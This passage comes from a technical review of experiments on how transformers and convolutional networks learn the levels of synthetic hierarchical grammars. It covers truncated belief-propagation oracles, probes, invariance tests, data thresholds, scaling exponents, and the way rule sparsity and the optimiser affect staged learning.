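Two networks with the same average loss can make quite different predictions, so a stricter test compares a network's predictions, sentence by sentence, with those of an algorithm that knows part of the tree. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues designed such a test in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (2024), for binary trees of depth four, with 16 tokens per sentence and four symbols. Their rules use every possible pair of symbols exactly once and have random, unequal probabilities. Equal probabilities would remove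 all correlations between tokens, as they do in the Random Hierarchy Model.

The test starts from an oracle, an algorithm that is given the rules and calculates the exact probability of any missing symbol. On a tree of fixed shape, belief propagation does this by passing messages along the branches. Each message contains one number per symbol, which measures how well that symbol fits the tokens on one side of the branch.

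In the toy grammar, the hidden token in "d b a _" must be b. On the upward pass through the tree, "d b" fits Y but not X, while "a _" fits both equally well. On the downward pass, the message from the root shows that the right-hand symbol is an X, which leaves only b. One upward pass and one downward pass are enough for any sentence.

To get an oracle that knows only part of the tree, Garnier-Brun and colleagues first define a filtered version of the grammar. (They number their filters from the root down, so their numbers run opposite to the levels used here.) A filter at level l works as follows:

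- Draw the root as usual.
- For each place at level l, calculate the probability of every symbol given the root, by following the path from the root down to that place.
- Draw each level-l symbol from these probabilities, independently of the others.
- Expand the level-l symbols into tokens with the ordinary rules.

The filtered sentences have the usual structure within each block of 2^l tokens, but the blocks are related only through the root. A filter at the root's level changes nothing. A filter at level 0 draws every token separately. In the toy grammar with the root F, it chooses a or c for the first place, b or d for the second, a or d for the third, and b or c for the last. It could produce "a d d c", although no symbol has "a d" as its children.

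Belief propagation on the filtered tree is a truncated oracle. Filtering removes the levels between the root and the cut but keeps a direct link to the root. Given "d b a _" again, the level-0 oracle infers from the first token that the root is G, and under G the last token is b or d with equal probability. It does not use the rule that links a to b. Its prediction depends on the most distant token and not on the blank's sibling, a, so a network that agrees with it is not relying only on nearby tokens.

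At every checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the network from some point in training, Garnier-Brun and colleagues gave the same sentences to the network and to each oracle. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, which for predictions p and q is

D = Σ p(x) log₂[p(x)/q(x)]

The measure is 0 only when the network's predictions and the oracle's are identical. If the network learns the levels from the bottom up, it should match the low-level oracles first and the higher-level ones later.

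This result can also be misread, because truncated oracles tend to be less certain than the full oracle, and a network that simply grows more confident may come near them. Suppose a network's prediction after "d b a" moves in a straight line from equal probabilities for the four tokens to certainty about b. Its divergence from the level-0 oracle (with the oracle's prediction as p) starts at 1 bit, falls to 0.79 and then rises without limit, so the network's prediction never matches the oracle's. A change in the nearest oracle in the expected order is therefore convincing only if the divergence also gets close to 0.

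Garnier-Brun and colleagues added a stronger check by testing a network on filtered sentences while it was being trained on ordinary ones. When the task was to name the root, accuracy on the most heavily filtered sentences rose and then fell to the value they had calculated for the full oracle on the same sentences. The fall shows that the network had begun to rely on relations between distant tokens, which the filter had removed, because general improvement would not have lowered accuracy.

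The comparison covered probabilities as well as right and wrong answers. With an unfiltered tree, the sentence determines the root, so a network can name every root correctly while its probabilities are only roughly right. In the masked-token task, the comparison also included random strings of tokens, on which the network's predictions still followed the oracle's, though less closely. This agreement makes it less likely that the network has only learned the right answers for familiar sentences.

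Parley truncates differently, giving the algorithm the actual rules up to a chosen level and treating every string above that level as equally likely. These trees vary in shape, with 1,872 possible shapes at depth three, so belief propagation on one fixed tree is not enough. Parley therefore uses the inside-outside algorithm, which sums the probabilities of all possible trees without listing them.

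The two kinds of truncation can give different predictions even at the same level. On the toy grammar, an oracle like Parley's, cut at level 1, would include the rules that X can be "a b" and Y can be "a c" but not which symbols go together. After "d b a" it would split its prediction between b and c. The filtered oracle at level 1 would predict b with certainty, because it keeps the link to the root, and in this grammar the root determines both level-1 symbols. Whether a model "has reached level 1" therefore depends on which oracle it is compared with. Parley used the truncated algorithm to calculate the height of a plateau, which is a weaker test than comparing predictions for each sentence.

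### Invariance tests

Agreement with an oracle measures a network's output. Cagnetta and Wyart test the intermediate layers using synonyms, which are strings that share a parent. They choose a hidden symbol in a sentence's tree and change the tokens below it, either by keeping the symbol and drawing its rule again or by replacing the symbol with another one. In "a b d b", a new rule for X can turn "a b" into "c d", whereas replacing X with Y gives "a c" or "d b". They then compare a layer's activity before and after the change.

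If the layer encodes the tokens, changing the rule applied to a hidden symbol and changing the symbol itself should move the layer's activity about equally far. If it encodes only the hidden symbol, a new rule should not move its activity, but a new symbol still should. The score is the movement caused by a new rule divided by the movement caused by a new symbol, so it falls from about 1 to about 0 as the layer stops responding to the choice of rule. The division is needed because a layer that ignored this part of the sentence would not respond to a new rule either. (Cagnetta and Wyart's printed definition uses similarities, which would make the ratio behave differently, but their plotted curves behave like a ratio of distances.)

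The test is least informative near the output. Once X is given, the rule below it does not affect the last token, so any network that predicts correctly must produce the same output after the rule changes, even if it has memorised all the strings. Invariance in an earlier layer is better evidence that the network groups synonyms before it makes its prediction.

Replacing a symbol can also make the input ungrammatical. Neither "a c d b" nor "d b d b" is a sentence of the toy grammar, so some of the movement may be a response to unfamiliar input.

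Cagnetta and Wyart applied the test only to convolutional networks whose layers match the levels of the tree. Each unit in these networks covers a known patch of the sentence, so the experimenter knows where a given hidden symbol should be represented. In a transformer, one position can collect information from many others, so the experimenter first has to decide where to look for that representation.

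### Shortening the context window

Another way to find out which tokens a network uses is to withhold some of them. The experimenter trains separate networks, one for each level l, that see only the last s^l − 1 tokens before the target. These tokens are the rest of the subtree under the target's level-l ancestor. For the toy grammar, one network would see only the third token and another would see all three.

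Cagnetta and Wyart compared transformers with short and long context windows on the Random Hierarchy Model. The short-window network's loss has to level off, because it can't fall below the minimum achievable from the tokens the network sees. The part of the curve before that is more informative. If both networks improve together until the short-window network levels off, the distant tokens had not been helping the long-window network up to that point. If it had learned to use those tokens first, its loss would have dropped below the other network's early in training.

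The comparison cannot show how a network uses the additional tokens. The network may have found the hidden symbols above them or memorised whole strings. Networks with different windows also learn differently, and Cagnetta and Wyart report that the learning curves depend noticeably on window size in ways their theory doesn't capture. However, the method does not require a known tree, so one can use it on ordinary text.

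### Probes for hidden symbols

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a hidden symbol from a network's activity while the network stays fixed. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a two-layer probe for each combination of network layer and tree level. Each probe learned from 16,384 labelled sentences to predict a token's ancestor from that token's representation.

Probe results are hard to interpret because the probe also learns. If a representation contained just the tokens "a b", a flexible probe could learn that "a b" comes from X, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network had learned this rule. A probe may also be able to infer part of the answer from a single token. In the toy grammar, a probe that sees only the first token can identify its parent 75% of the time, since c in that position always comes from X and d always comes from Y. Accuracy of 75% there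 would therefore show nothing about what the network has learned.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues gave each probe the representation at only one position, which cannot determine a high ancestor unless the network has already brought in information from the other tokens. They trained the probes for every layer on the same labelled sentences, so differences in training data could not explain a gap between layers. They also trained probes on only the first and last positions and tested them on all positions. Accuracy dropped, but the differences between layers remained.

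In their most convincing control, they trained probes on networks that had learned from filtered sentences, then tested the probes on ordinary sentences, whose tokens do determine every ancestor. The probes recovered ancestors accurately only up to the level of the filter. If the probes had been computing the tree themselves, they should have recovered the higher ancestors too.

Parley used linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity. These probes are less able to compute a symbol themselves, but they may miss one that the network stores in a more complicated form. Parley's transformers process tokens from left to right, so no position has information about later tokens. Parley therefore probed for each symbol at the last token that symbol covers. For the left-hand symbol of a toy sentence, this would be the second token.

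Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval ask whether transformers trained on balanced brackets use the hierarchy that probes find in them. Answering this requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the model's activations and observes whether its predictions change.

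### Order across data, training steps and layers

Researchers use "order" for results along three axes: training-set size, training steps, and the layers of a finished network. Cagnetta and Wyart measured losses and invariance scores as functions of training-set size. Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared networks with oracles over training steps. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta draw new sentences at every step, so training steps and the amount of data are nearly the same axis. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' masked-token networks typically went through a fixed training set about a thousand times, so a level that appeared late needed more training, but not necessarily more data.

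Order across layers is a separate question. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, trained transformers to predict the next token of sentences from probabilistic context-free grammars and then probed their layers. Early layers collected local patterns, and later layers combined them into a compact summary from which the network predicted the next token. They call this a local-to-global mechanism. They also constructed by hand a transformer that parses sentences from grammars with two children per symbol. Its number of layers grows only logarithmically with sentence length, and the trained networks closely resembled it.

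This result describes how a trained network processes one sentence, not the order in which it learned the grammar's levels. Each layer works with the output of earlier layers, so a network naturally assembles small units before large ones. A network that learned both levels of the toy grammar at the same training step could still identify X and Y in one layer and F in the next. Finding out which level the network learned first requires probing it at several points during training.

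Parley trained separate probes for every layer at four checkpoints between step 1,024 and step 2,097,152. Comparing the layers at one checkpoint shows the order of processing, while comparing the checkpoints at one layer shows the order of learning. The two orders differed. In the finished networks, processing went up the tree until around the middle layer, where the highest symbol that Parley probed became readable, and then back down as the remaining layers refined the prediction of the token.

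| Instrument | Question it answers | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and entropy floors | How much of the available information do the predictions use? | Nested floors fix the order of crossing times; ambiguity can add plateaus |
| Truncated oracle | Do the predictions match exact inference with part of the tree? | A network can pass near an oracle without matching it; the answer depends on the kind of truncation |
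| Invariance test | Does a layer encode a hidden symbol or the tokens below it? | Near the output, invariance follows from correct predictions |
| Shortened context window | Which tokens does an improvement depend on? | Hidden symbols and memorised strings can give the same curve |
| Probe | Can one read a hidden symbol from a layer? | The probe may work out the symbol itself; the network may not use it |

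## Fixed-tree experiments: how closely transformers follow the bottom-up order

Transformers that predict tokens learn the levels of a fixed, balanced tree from the bottom up, as the calculation predicts. The calculation also predicts how much data each level should take and how quickly this amount should grow with the number of rules. So far, the results agree well with the predicted order, fairly well with the predicted growth, and only roughly with the predicted amounts.

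### Steps in the loss as the training set grows

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on Random Hierarchy Models with v = 32, s = 2 and L = 3, using either 8 or 11 rules per hidden symbol. The transformers contained only attention layers, in which each position collects information from the others, because they had found that the other usual components made no difference on this kind of data. They averaged each learning curve over eight runs with different data and initial weights.

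As the training set grew, the loss on new sentences fell in steps. The steps came near the predicted thresholds, and the loss between them was close to the predicted upper bounds. Transformers with shorter context windows showed only the steps whose necessary tokens fit in the window. Cagnetta and Wyart call this "good qualitative agreement", which seems right, since they drew the predictions over the transformers' learning curves but did not measure where each step falls.

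The third step has the least support. The largest training sets had about 4 million examples, which is above the third threshold for 8 rules (1.4 million) but below the one for 11 rules (7.9 million).

To test how the thresholds grow with m, Cagnetta and Wyart trained convolutional networks with one layer for each level of the tree, on grammars with v = 11 and s = 3. Dividing the training set sizes by P_1 lined up the first steps for different values of m, as expected if the first threshold is proportional to P_1. Dividing by vm³ lined up the second steps. The first two thresholds therefore grow with m as predicted, at least in convolutional networks. Testing higher steps in the same way would take too much data.

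Two other results from the convolutional networks did not fit the calculation. The data needed for the first step was proportional to the length of the context window, even though only the siblings are useful at that stage. This is expected from theories of shallow networks, because a network that has to find a few relevant inputs among many generally needs data in proportion to the total number of inputs. Also, on a grammar with v = 64, m = 8 and L = 4, the convolutional networks reached the third step with less data than predicted, and with less than a transformer needed on the same grammar.

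Cagnetta and Wyart looked for hidden symbols only in convolutional networks, with v = 16, m = 4 and L = 4. With larger training sets, the upper layers stopped responding to which rule expanded a hidden symbol but still responded to the symbol itself, so these networks were grouping synonyms. This happened for level 1 first, then for levels 2 and 3, at about the same training set sizes as the steps in the loss. We can't conclude the same about the transformers from their loss curves, because at the first two levels memorising strings takes about as much data as grouping them.

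### Hidden symbols in transformers

In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained four-layer transformers on grammars with v = 24, m = 6, s = 2 and L = 4, so each sentence had 16 tokens. Each training step used 128 newly generated sentences, so the amount of data was proportional to the number of steps. They replaced the earlier upper bounds on the loss with exact entropy floors, averaged over 64 grammars. The transformers' loss moved from one floor to the next through all four levels.

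During training, Cagnetta and colleagues changed parts of the input and measured how much the last layer's activity changed. After the first drop in the loss, the layer responded only when they replaced the second-to-last token, which is the sibling of the one to be predicted. It then began to respond when they replaced hidden symbols, starting with those at the lowest level. At each stage, its activity also became sensitive to the choice of rule below the symbol, but this sensitivity soon faded. One reading is that the network first reacts to particular strings and then learns which of them are synonyms.

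The fading is weak evidence for hidden symbols, because invariance means little so close to the output. The sequence in which the layer begins to respond is better evidence for the order of learning, because it could have been reversed, whereas the loss can only cross nested floors in one order.

### Why convolutional networks need less data

The third step comes early in convolutional networks because of weight sharing: the network applies the same weights at every position. Once it can recognise level-1 symbols in one place, it can recognise them throughout the sentence. A transformer also uses the same weights at every position, but it has no built-in grouping of neighbouring tokens, and its loss improves as if it had to learn the symbols in each place separately.

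This matters from the third level up. To use the first half of an eight-token sentence, a transformer must detect correlations between the last token and pairs of tokens in that half. A convolutional network can instead use the level-1 symbols it has already learned for those pairs, which are closer to the last token in the tree. Each link on the path between two symbols multiplies the number of examples needed to detect their correlation by m. Going up a level adds a link on both branches of the path for a transformer, but only on the branch leading to the last token for a convolutional network, which can start the other branch from the highest symbols it has already learned.

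For a transformer, the thresholds are the same P_l as before, which grow as m^(2l−1). For a convolutional network, from level 2 up, they are

P_l = v m^(l+1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

The table gives the results for v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, with a fourth level added.

| Level | Examples needed by a transformer | Examples needed by a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21,800 | 21,800 |
| 3 | 1.4 million | 175,000 |
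| 4 | 89 million | 1.4 million |

Each new level also reduces the excess loss, which is the amount by which the loss exceeds its final value in a very deep tree. It does so by a factor of f = m/v^(s−1), the fraction of possible strings that are legal. Putting the two together gives a scaling law for each architecture:

transformer: excess loss ∝ P^(log f / (2 log m))

convolutional network: excess loss ∝ P^(log f / log m)

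Both exponents are negative because f is less than 1, and the exponent for convolutional networks is twice as large in magnitude. With v = 16 and m = 4, one of the settings in which Cagnetta and colleagues compared the two, the exponents are −1/2 for transformers and −1 for convolutional networks. Reducing the excess loss to a tenth takes 100 times as much data for a transformer and ten times as much for a convolutional network.

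The measured curves followed these slopes for several combinations of v and m. Cagnetta and colleagues had trained the transformers and convolutional networks with different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights, so they repeated the transformer experiment with the convolutional networks' optimiser. The transformer then learned later, but its loss fell with the same slope.

They also trained locally connected networks, which have the same small windows as convolutional networks but separate weights for each position. These kept up with the convolutional networks for the first two steps and then fell behind. From there, their loss curve had the same shape as the transformer's, apart from a constant factor in the number of steps. This is strong evidence that the convolutional networks' advantage comes from sharing weights and not from small windows.

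So the exponents match, although four steps are few for testing a power law. We can infer little from this about the exact positions of the steps, because changing the optimiser shifts the whole curve and the theory has no term for the optimiser. The comparison also shows that thresholds depend on the architecture as well as the grammar. All three architectures learned the levels in the same order, but the amount of data they needed for the upper levels depended on what they could reuse from the lower ones.

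Cagnetta and colleagues took the formula for convolutional networks from work on diffusion models, which generate data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (2025), Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues found that these models learn a grammar's rules by grouping features that occur in similar contexts. Higher-level features, which depend on longer contexts, took more data to learn. A model trained on a medium-sized dataset therefore generated data that were coherent over short stretches but not as a whole. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that diffusion models trained on web text and on images also generate longer coherent stretches with more training. The bottom-up order therefore also appears in networks trained on tasks other than predicting the last token.

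### Levels within a single training run

In the four-symbol grammar of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, all 4.3 billion possible strings of 16 tokens are sentences, so a network has to learn which strings are more probable rather than which are allowed. The rules are also the same at every level, whereas a Random Hierarchy Model has a new set for each. The networks were standard four-layer transformers trained on 2^17 or 2^18 sentences (about 131,000 or 262,000).

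Accuracy on masked-token prediction rose in clear steps during training. Garnier-Brun and colleagues matched these steps to levels of the tree by testing the network on filtered sentences, which lack the structure above a chosen level. The network learned the lowest levels first. Its predictions also approached those of truncated oracles that used more and more of the tree, and ended close to those of the full oracle.

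The transformers learned to classify roots in about ten passes through the training set, but took about 1,000 to learn to predict masked tokens. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also found that masked-token prediction required more data. They attribute this to the lack of root labels, which give the network a signal from the top of the tree. Without them, the network has to pick out the weak correlations between distant tokens.

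Even in root classification, the network learned the levels one after another within a training run. Its predictions first resembled those of an oracle that uses only what each token separately implies about the root, and then those of oracles that also account for how the tokens combine. This is compatible with the single data threshold for root classification in the Random Hierarchy Model, since levels that share a threshold can still take different numbers of training steps to learn. The grammars differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

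Garnier-Brun and colleagues also examined the trained networks' attention maps, which show how much each position draws on each of the others. In a network trained on complete sentences, attention followed the tree, grouping tokens in pairs and then in larger blocks from one layer to the next. In networks trained on filtered sentences, the blocks were about as large as the filter allowed, and with the strongest filter there was no visible pattern. Similarly, probes on each layer accurately identified a token's ancestors up to roughly that layer's own level and were less accurate above it.

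Both results concern the order of processing in a trained network, so they aren't direct evidence about the order of learning. They do support the view that the network had found the hidden symbols. So does the fact that, after training on masked tokens, a network needed far fewer labelled sentences to learn to classify roots, even when its existing weights stayed fixed.

This experiment confirms the order but doesn't test the positions of the steps or the exponents. The thresholds are much harder to calculate when the rule probabilities are unequal, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues left that calculation for later work. Nearly all their results come from one random draw of the rules. They show three other draws for root classification, where the transformers performed similarly, and they expect their other results to hold across draws too. With only four symbols, draws can differ considerably,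 so it would be worth repeating the masked-token experiment on several draws.

### Distance, height and strength

A more basic objection is that these results may not show that networks learn a tree level by level. In a balanced tree, tokens that are further apart tend to have a higher common ancestor and a weaker correlation. The loss would therefore fall in the same steps whether a network learned short distances, low ancestors or strong correlations first.

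Last-token prediction can't distinguish distance from height at all, because a token's distance from the last one fixes the height of their common ancestor.

The middle of the sentence is a better test of whether distance sets the order. In an eight-token sentence with two children per symbol, the fourth token is next to the third, which is its sibling, and the fifth, which shares only the root with it. A network predicting the fourth token would learn to use both neighbours at about the same time if distance set the order, but would learn to use the third long before the fifth if height or correlation strength did. In a Random Hierarchy Model, the fourth and fifth tokens are typically as weakly correlated as the first and last, because both pairs are six links apart in the tree.

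Garnier-Brun and colleagues masked tokens at random positions, including next to high boundaries, and their results are evidence against the network simply relying on nearby tokens. In their truncated oracles, only the root links neighbours on opposite sides of a high boundary, so a network that relied on distance alone should not come close to each oracle in turn. The attention maps also show blocks that line up with the boundaries. But both measures average over many positions. A more direct test would mask the eighth token of a 16-token sentence and track separately, throughout training, how much the prediction depends on the seventh token and on the ninth.

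Height and strength are harder to separate, because in a Random Hierarchy Model the typical correlation between two tokens depends only on the number of links between them. In the comparison of architectures, the tree is the same but one network has access to stronger correlations at the upper levels, and it learns those levels with less data. This suggests that strength matters, and that height matters mainly because correlations usually weaken with height.

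One can also write a grammar in which the two come apart completely:

- F → X X and G → Y Y
- X → a c or X → a d
- Y → b c or Y → b d

If the two roots are equally likely, and so are the two rules for X and for Y, the first token of a sentence is independent of its sibling, the second. The third token always matches the first, although the two share only the root. A network trained on these sentences would have to learn the link through the root first, because the siblings have no correlation to learn from. Randomly drawn rules with many symbols rarely produce anything like this. The bottom-up order in the Random Hierarchy Model therefore arises because correlations typically fall with height, and a tree alone doesn't guarantee that order.

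The strength of correlations between single tokens doesn't explain everything either. Garnier-Brun and colleagues point out that the correlations in their grammar show no visible steps, yet their networks learned in steps. So the loss in a Random Hierarchy Model may not fall in steps just because these correlations do.

Correlations between single tokens also account for little of the improvement. With v = 32 and m = 8, one of the nearest cousins alone gives only about 0.02 nats (roughly half of v⁴ × C_2²) of information about the last token. Making full use of the sibling and both cousins together lowers the upper bound on the loss by about 1 nat. The weak correlations may reveal which strings are synonyms, but most of the gain comes from combining several tokens.

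### Learning by the number of tokens involved

That leaves another possible explanation for the steps, that a network learns dependences between two tokens first, then among three, then among four, whether or not the data come from a tree. Physicists use the term "n-body interaction" for a dependence among n tokens that does not reduce to dependences among fewer.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, tested this on synthetic sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of ten. Only four-body interactions determined the probability of each sequence. These could involve tokens anywhere in the sequence, so the data had no hierarchy, and nearby tokens were no more likely to interact than distant ones.

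These experiments used a simplified transformer in which the attention between two positions does not depend on the tokens there. The advantage is that the number of layers fixes the largest interaction the network can represent, which is 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens for n layers. One layer can represent interactions among up to two tokens, two layers up to three, and three layers up to five.

The three-layer network's loss first levelled off at the value for the best two-body approximation of the data, then at the value for the best three-body approximation, and finally approached the minimum. The layers began to change one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. This seems to happen because connections that bypass the lower layers give the last layer direct access to the tokens, which is all it needs for two-body interactions. The network learned the simplest structure in its last layer,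 so the order of layers is not necessarily the order of learning.

Rende and colleagues then turned to text, where nobody knows the true interactions. They trained their simplified transformers on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. They used these models to generate altered versions of the data, called clones, with interactions among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens. Next they trained a standard transformer on the original stories and tested it on the clones.

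For roughly the first 6,000 training steps, its loss was about the same on all of them. On the three-body clone it changed little after about 10,000 steps, on the nine-body clone it levelled off after about 30,000, and on the 33-body clone it was still falling at 100,000. A model trained to predict the next token showed a similar pattern, as did a masked-token model trained on Wikipedia articles.

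This account also predicts a bottom-up order on a balanced tree, because the number of tokens involved rises with the level. When s is 2, a token and its sibling make two tokens, the level-2 subtree has four, and the level-3 subtree has eight. The account has the advantage of explaining steps in data without a tree. It also fits the results of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, who found a staircase even though the correlations had no matching one.

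This explanation is incomplete, though. Rende and colleagues do not predict how long each stage should take or how much data it should need. The theory based on correlations does, and the experiments support its predictions about how the first two thresholds grow with m and how the loss falls with more data. The number of tokens also can't explain why a network learns to use the sibling before the cousins, since the last token has a two-body dependence on both. After the first drop in the loss, the last layer of Cagnetta and colleagues' transformers responded only to the sibling. This favours the correlation account only slightly, because the two-body signal from the cousins is so weak that a network could be using it without much visible effect.

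The results on text are inconclusive because the clones limit how many tokens can interact but not how far apart or how strongly correlated they are. The interactions that the model learned early may therefore also have been the strongest ones. Rende and colleagues also acknowledge that their sampling method may have left unwanted correlations in the clones.

The two accounts may well describe different parts of the same process. The strength of the correlations would determine when a network can detect that a group of tokens matters, and the number of tokens it has to combine would determine how much it gains and perhaps how long that takes. Telling the accounts apart would require a grammar in which a strong dependence among three tokens competes with a weak one between two.

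## When rule probabilities decide whether levels arrive in turn

In a Random Hierarchy Model, all the rules for a symbol are equally probable, and transformers learn the levels one after another. Unequal probabilities can change this. If each symbol uses only a few rules, a transformer may learn to use siblings and cousins at the same time. If each symbol has a few common rules and many rare ones, the transformer may still be learning the rare rules of one level when it begins to use the next.

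### Dense and sparse grammars

The Random Language Model (RLM) is the family of grammars with random rule weights that DeGiuli introduced. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta use a version with a fixed binary tree, in which tokens and hidden symbols come from one vocabulary of v symbols. Any ordered pair of symbols can be the children of any parent, so each parent has v² possible rules. For every rule i → j k, the experimenter draws a number g from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ln v. The probability of the rule is then

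Q(i → j k) = exp(β g_ijk) / Σ exp(β g_ij′k′)

where the sum runs over all pairs j′, k′. The numbers g stay fixed for the whole dataset, and the same rules apply at every level of the tree.

The parameter β controls how unequal the probabilities are. At β = 0 all v² rules are equally likely and the sentences are pure noise. As β increases, the rules with the largest g take up more of the probability, until each parent uses just one rule. (DeGiuli describes the same change as cooling, so a high temperature corresponds to a low β.)

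The effective number of rules per symbol is M = e^S, where S is the entropy of a symbol's rule probabilities in nats, averaged over all symbols. If every symbol had eight equally probable rules, M would be 8, so M corresponds to m in the Random Hierarchy Model. A symbol that used one rule 90% of the time and another 10% would have about 1.4 effective rules.

When v is large, M grows as v^(2−β²/2) if β is below 2, and is a small number that doesn't grow with v if β is above 2. If we write each g as x ln v, about v^(2−x²/2) of a parent's v² rules have a value near x, and each of these has a weight of v^(βx). The product of these two quantities is largest at x = β, so the roughly v^(2−β²/2) rules near that value account for most of the probability. But a parent is unlikely to have any rule with x above 2, because the expected number falls below one. When β is above 2, the few rules with the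 largest weights therefore have most of the probability.

Grammars with β well below 2 are dense, and those with β well above 2 are sparse. For v = 48 and β = 1.2, the formula gives about 142 effective rules out of a possible 2,304. At β = 6, each symbol uses only a few rules.

*Phase structure of the Random Language Model* locates the change at β = 2 by treating the choice of a rule as a random energy model, a standard physics model of disordered materials. It also finds two changes at lower β in the limit of a large vocabulary. Siblings become correlated at about β = 0.7, and symbols stop being equally common at β = 1. A grammar with β = 1.2 is past both points, so its sentences contain something to learn even though it is dense. In grammars of practical size, all these changes are gradual.

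The same paper suggests that natural languages lie near β = 2, because at that value the number of distinct symbols in a text grows roughly as the square root of its length, as the number of distinct words does in real text. This evidence is weak, since drawing words independently from a suitable frequency distribution produces the same growth without any grammar, but it is still a reason to study the intermediate case as well as the two extremes.

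### Two descents or one

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta trained small two-layer transformers (1.6 million parameters at v = 48) to predict the last token of four-token sentences. They used 128 new sentences at every step and the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They averaged each result over eight runs, each with its own grammar and initial weights.

On the dense grammar with β = 1.2 and v = 48, the loss fell to H₁, the entropy floor given the sibling alone. It stayed there until training had run roughly a thousand times as long, then fell to H₂, the floor given all three preceding tokens. On the sparse grammar with β = 6, the loss fell to H₂ without stopping at H₁.

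Relative to the drop that the sibling provides, the further drop from H₁ to H₂ is larger in the sparse grammar (β = 6) than at β = 1.2. The sparse grammar's lack of a plateau is therefore not because its cousins add little once the sibling is known.

The time to get halfway through each drop also scales very differently with vocabulary size in the two grammars. The table gives the fitted exponents and the effect they imply for doubling the vocabulary.

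| Grammar | Learning to use the sibling | Learning to use the full context | Effect of doubling v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, β = 1.2 | v^1.00 (± 0.02) | v^3.04 (± 0.34) | Sibling takes 2 times as long, full context about 8 times |
| Intermediate, β = 2 | v^0.73 (± 0.04) | v^2.06 (± 0.37) | Sibling takes 1.7 times as long, full context about 4 times |
| Sparse, β = 6 | v^0.44 (± 0.03), one descent | Same descent | Everything takes 1.4 times as long |

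Doubling the vocabulary therefore multiplies the ratio between the two learning times by about 4 on the dense grammar and by 2.5 at β = 2, but hardly changes it on the sparse grammar. Going from 12 symbols to 48 would make the full context take nearly 70 times as long to learn on the dense grammar, but less than twice as long on the sparse one.

The widening plateau on the dense grammar, and not the order of the two crossing times, is the evidence for learning in stages.

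The exponents themselves are less secure. The vocabularies ranged only from 12 to 64 symbols, and with 64 the dense runs did not finish learning the full context. The runs at β = 2 used a smaller network and smaller batches, and the one with 48 symbols only partly completed its second drop. The sibling exponent on the dense grammar also depends on the threshold for counting a level as learned, and at its highest value, 1.45, doubling v would make learning take 2.7 times as long instead of twice. (For the halfway point, the paper gives 1.05 in one place and 1.00 in another.)

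The work is only a preprint. Its trees have two levels, so the results can't show whether a third level of a dense grammar would take longer by another factor of v², or whether a transformer would still learn a deep sparse grammar in a single descent.

### Where the exponents 1 and 1/2 come from

The exponents for the sibling also appear without a hierarchy. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta also trained one-layer transformers on two-token sentences, with vocabulary sizes v from 32 to 256. The loss always fell in a single descent, but the time this took grew roughly as v on dense grammars and as √v on sparse ones. Changing β within either regime changed the time by a constant factor but not the exponent.

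They derive both exponents for a much simpler learner, a table with one score for every pair of tokens. The predicted probability of token k after token j is proportional to the exponential of the pair's score. All scores start at 0, so the first prediction is uniform. The time a score needs to reach its target depends on three quantities:

- The signal is the average gradient, meaning the average push that a training sentence gives to the score.
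- The noise is the standard deviation of this push from one sentence to another.
- The distance is how far the score has to move.

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves a score in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides the gradient by its typical recent size. If the noise is much larger than the signal, this typical size is just the noise, reduced by averaging over the B sentences in a batch. The number of steps is then about

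steps ≈ (distance × noise) / (signal × learning rate × √B)

In the sparsest case, each parent has one rule, so there are v rules and each produces its pair of tokens in 1/v of the sentences. Each occurrence of the pair pushes the score up by about 1, and other sentences have almost no effect. The signal is therefore about 1/v, and the variance is also about 1/v, which makes the noise 1/√v. The distance is about ln v, because the network has to go from a uniform guess to near certainty. Dividing the distance by the signal-to-noise ratio gives √v × ln v steps, or roughly the square root of v.

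For example, if v goes from 100 to 400, the signal falls from 1/100 to 1/400 and the noise from 1/10 to 1/20. The signal-to-noise ratio only halves, so learning takes about twice as long, apart from the logarithm.

On a dense grammar, every pair of tokens occurs in about 1/v² of the sentences, so the noise is about 1/v. The uniform guess is nearly right, and the signal is the correlation C between the two tokens. The distance is the relative error of the uniform guess, which is v²C. The number of steps is therefore proportional to v²C × (1/v) / C = v. A weaker correlation weakens the signal but also shortens the distance the score has to move. These two effects cancel, so the exponent is the same for different dense grammars.

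SGD does not divide by the noise, so the number of steps is the distance divided by the signal. That gives an exponent of 1 for sparse grammars (again ignoring a logarithm) and 2 for dense ones. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta trained all their transformers with Adam, so these predictions still need testing.

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, found a similar contrast between optimisers in data without a tree. They analysed a linear model that predicts each word from the one before, on data where the frequency of the k-th most common word is proportional to 1/k. To get close to the minimum loss, gradient descent needs a number of steps almost proportional to the vocabulary size. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and is a common stand-in for Adam, needs a number proportional to the square root of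 the vocabulary size. On web text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the loss followed these predictions closely.

Kunstner and Bach's result supports the claim that learning times depend on the optimiser as well as the data, but it does not confirm the argument about noise. They use the whole dataset at every step, so there is no sampling noise. Gradient descent is slow in their setting because rare words have small gradients.

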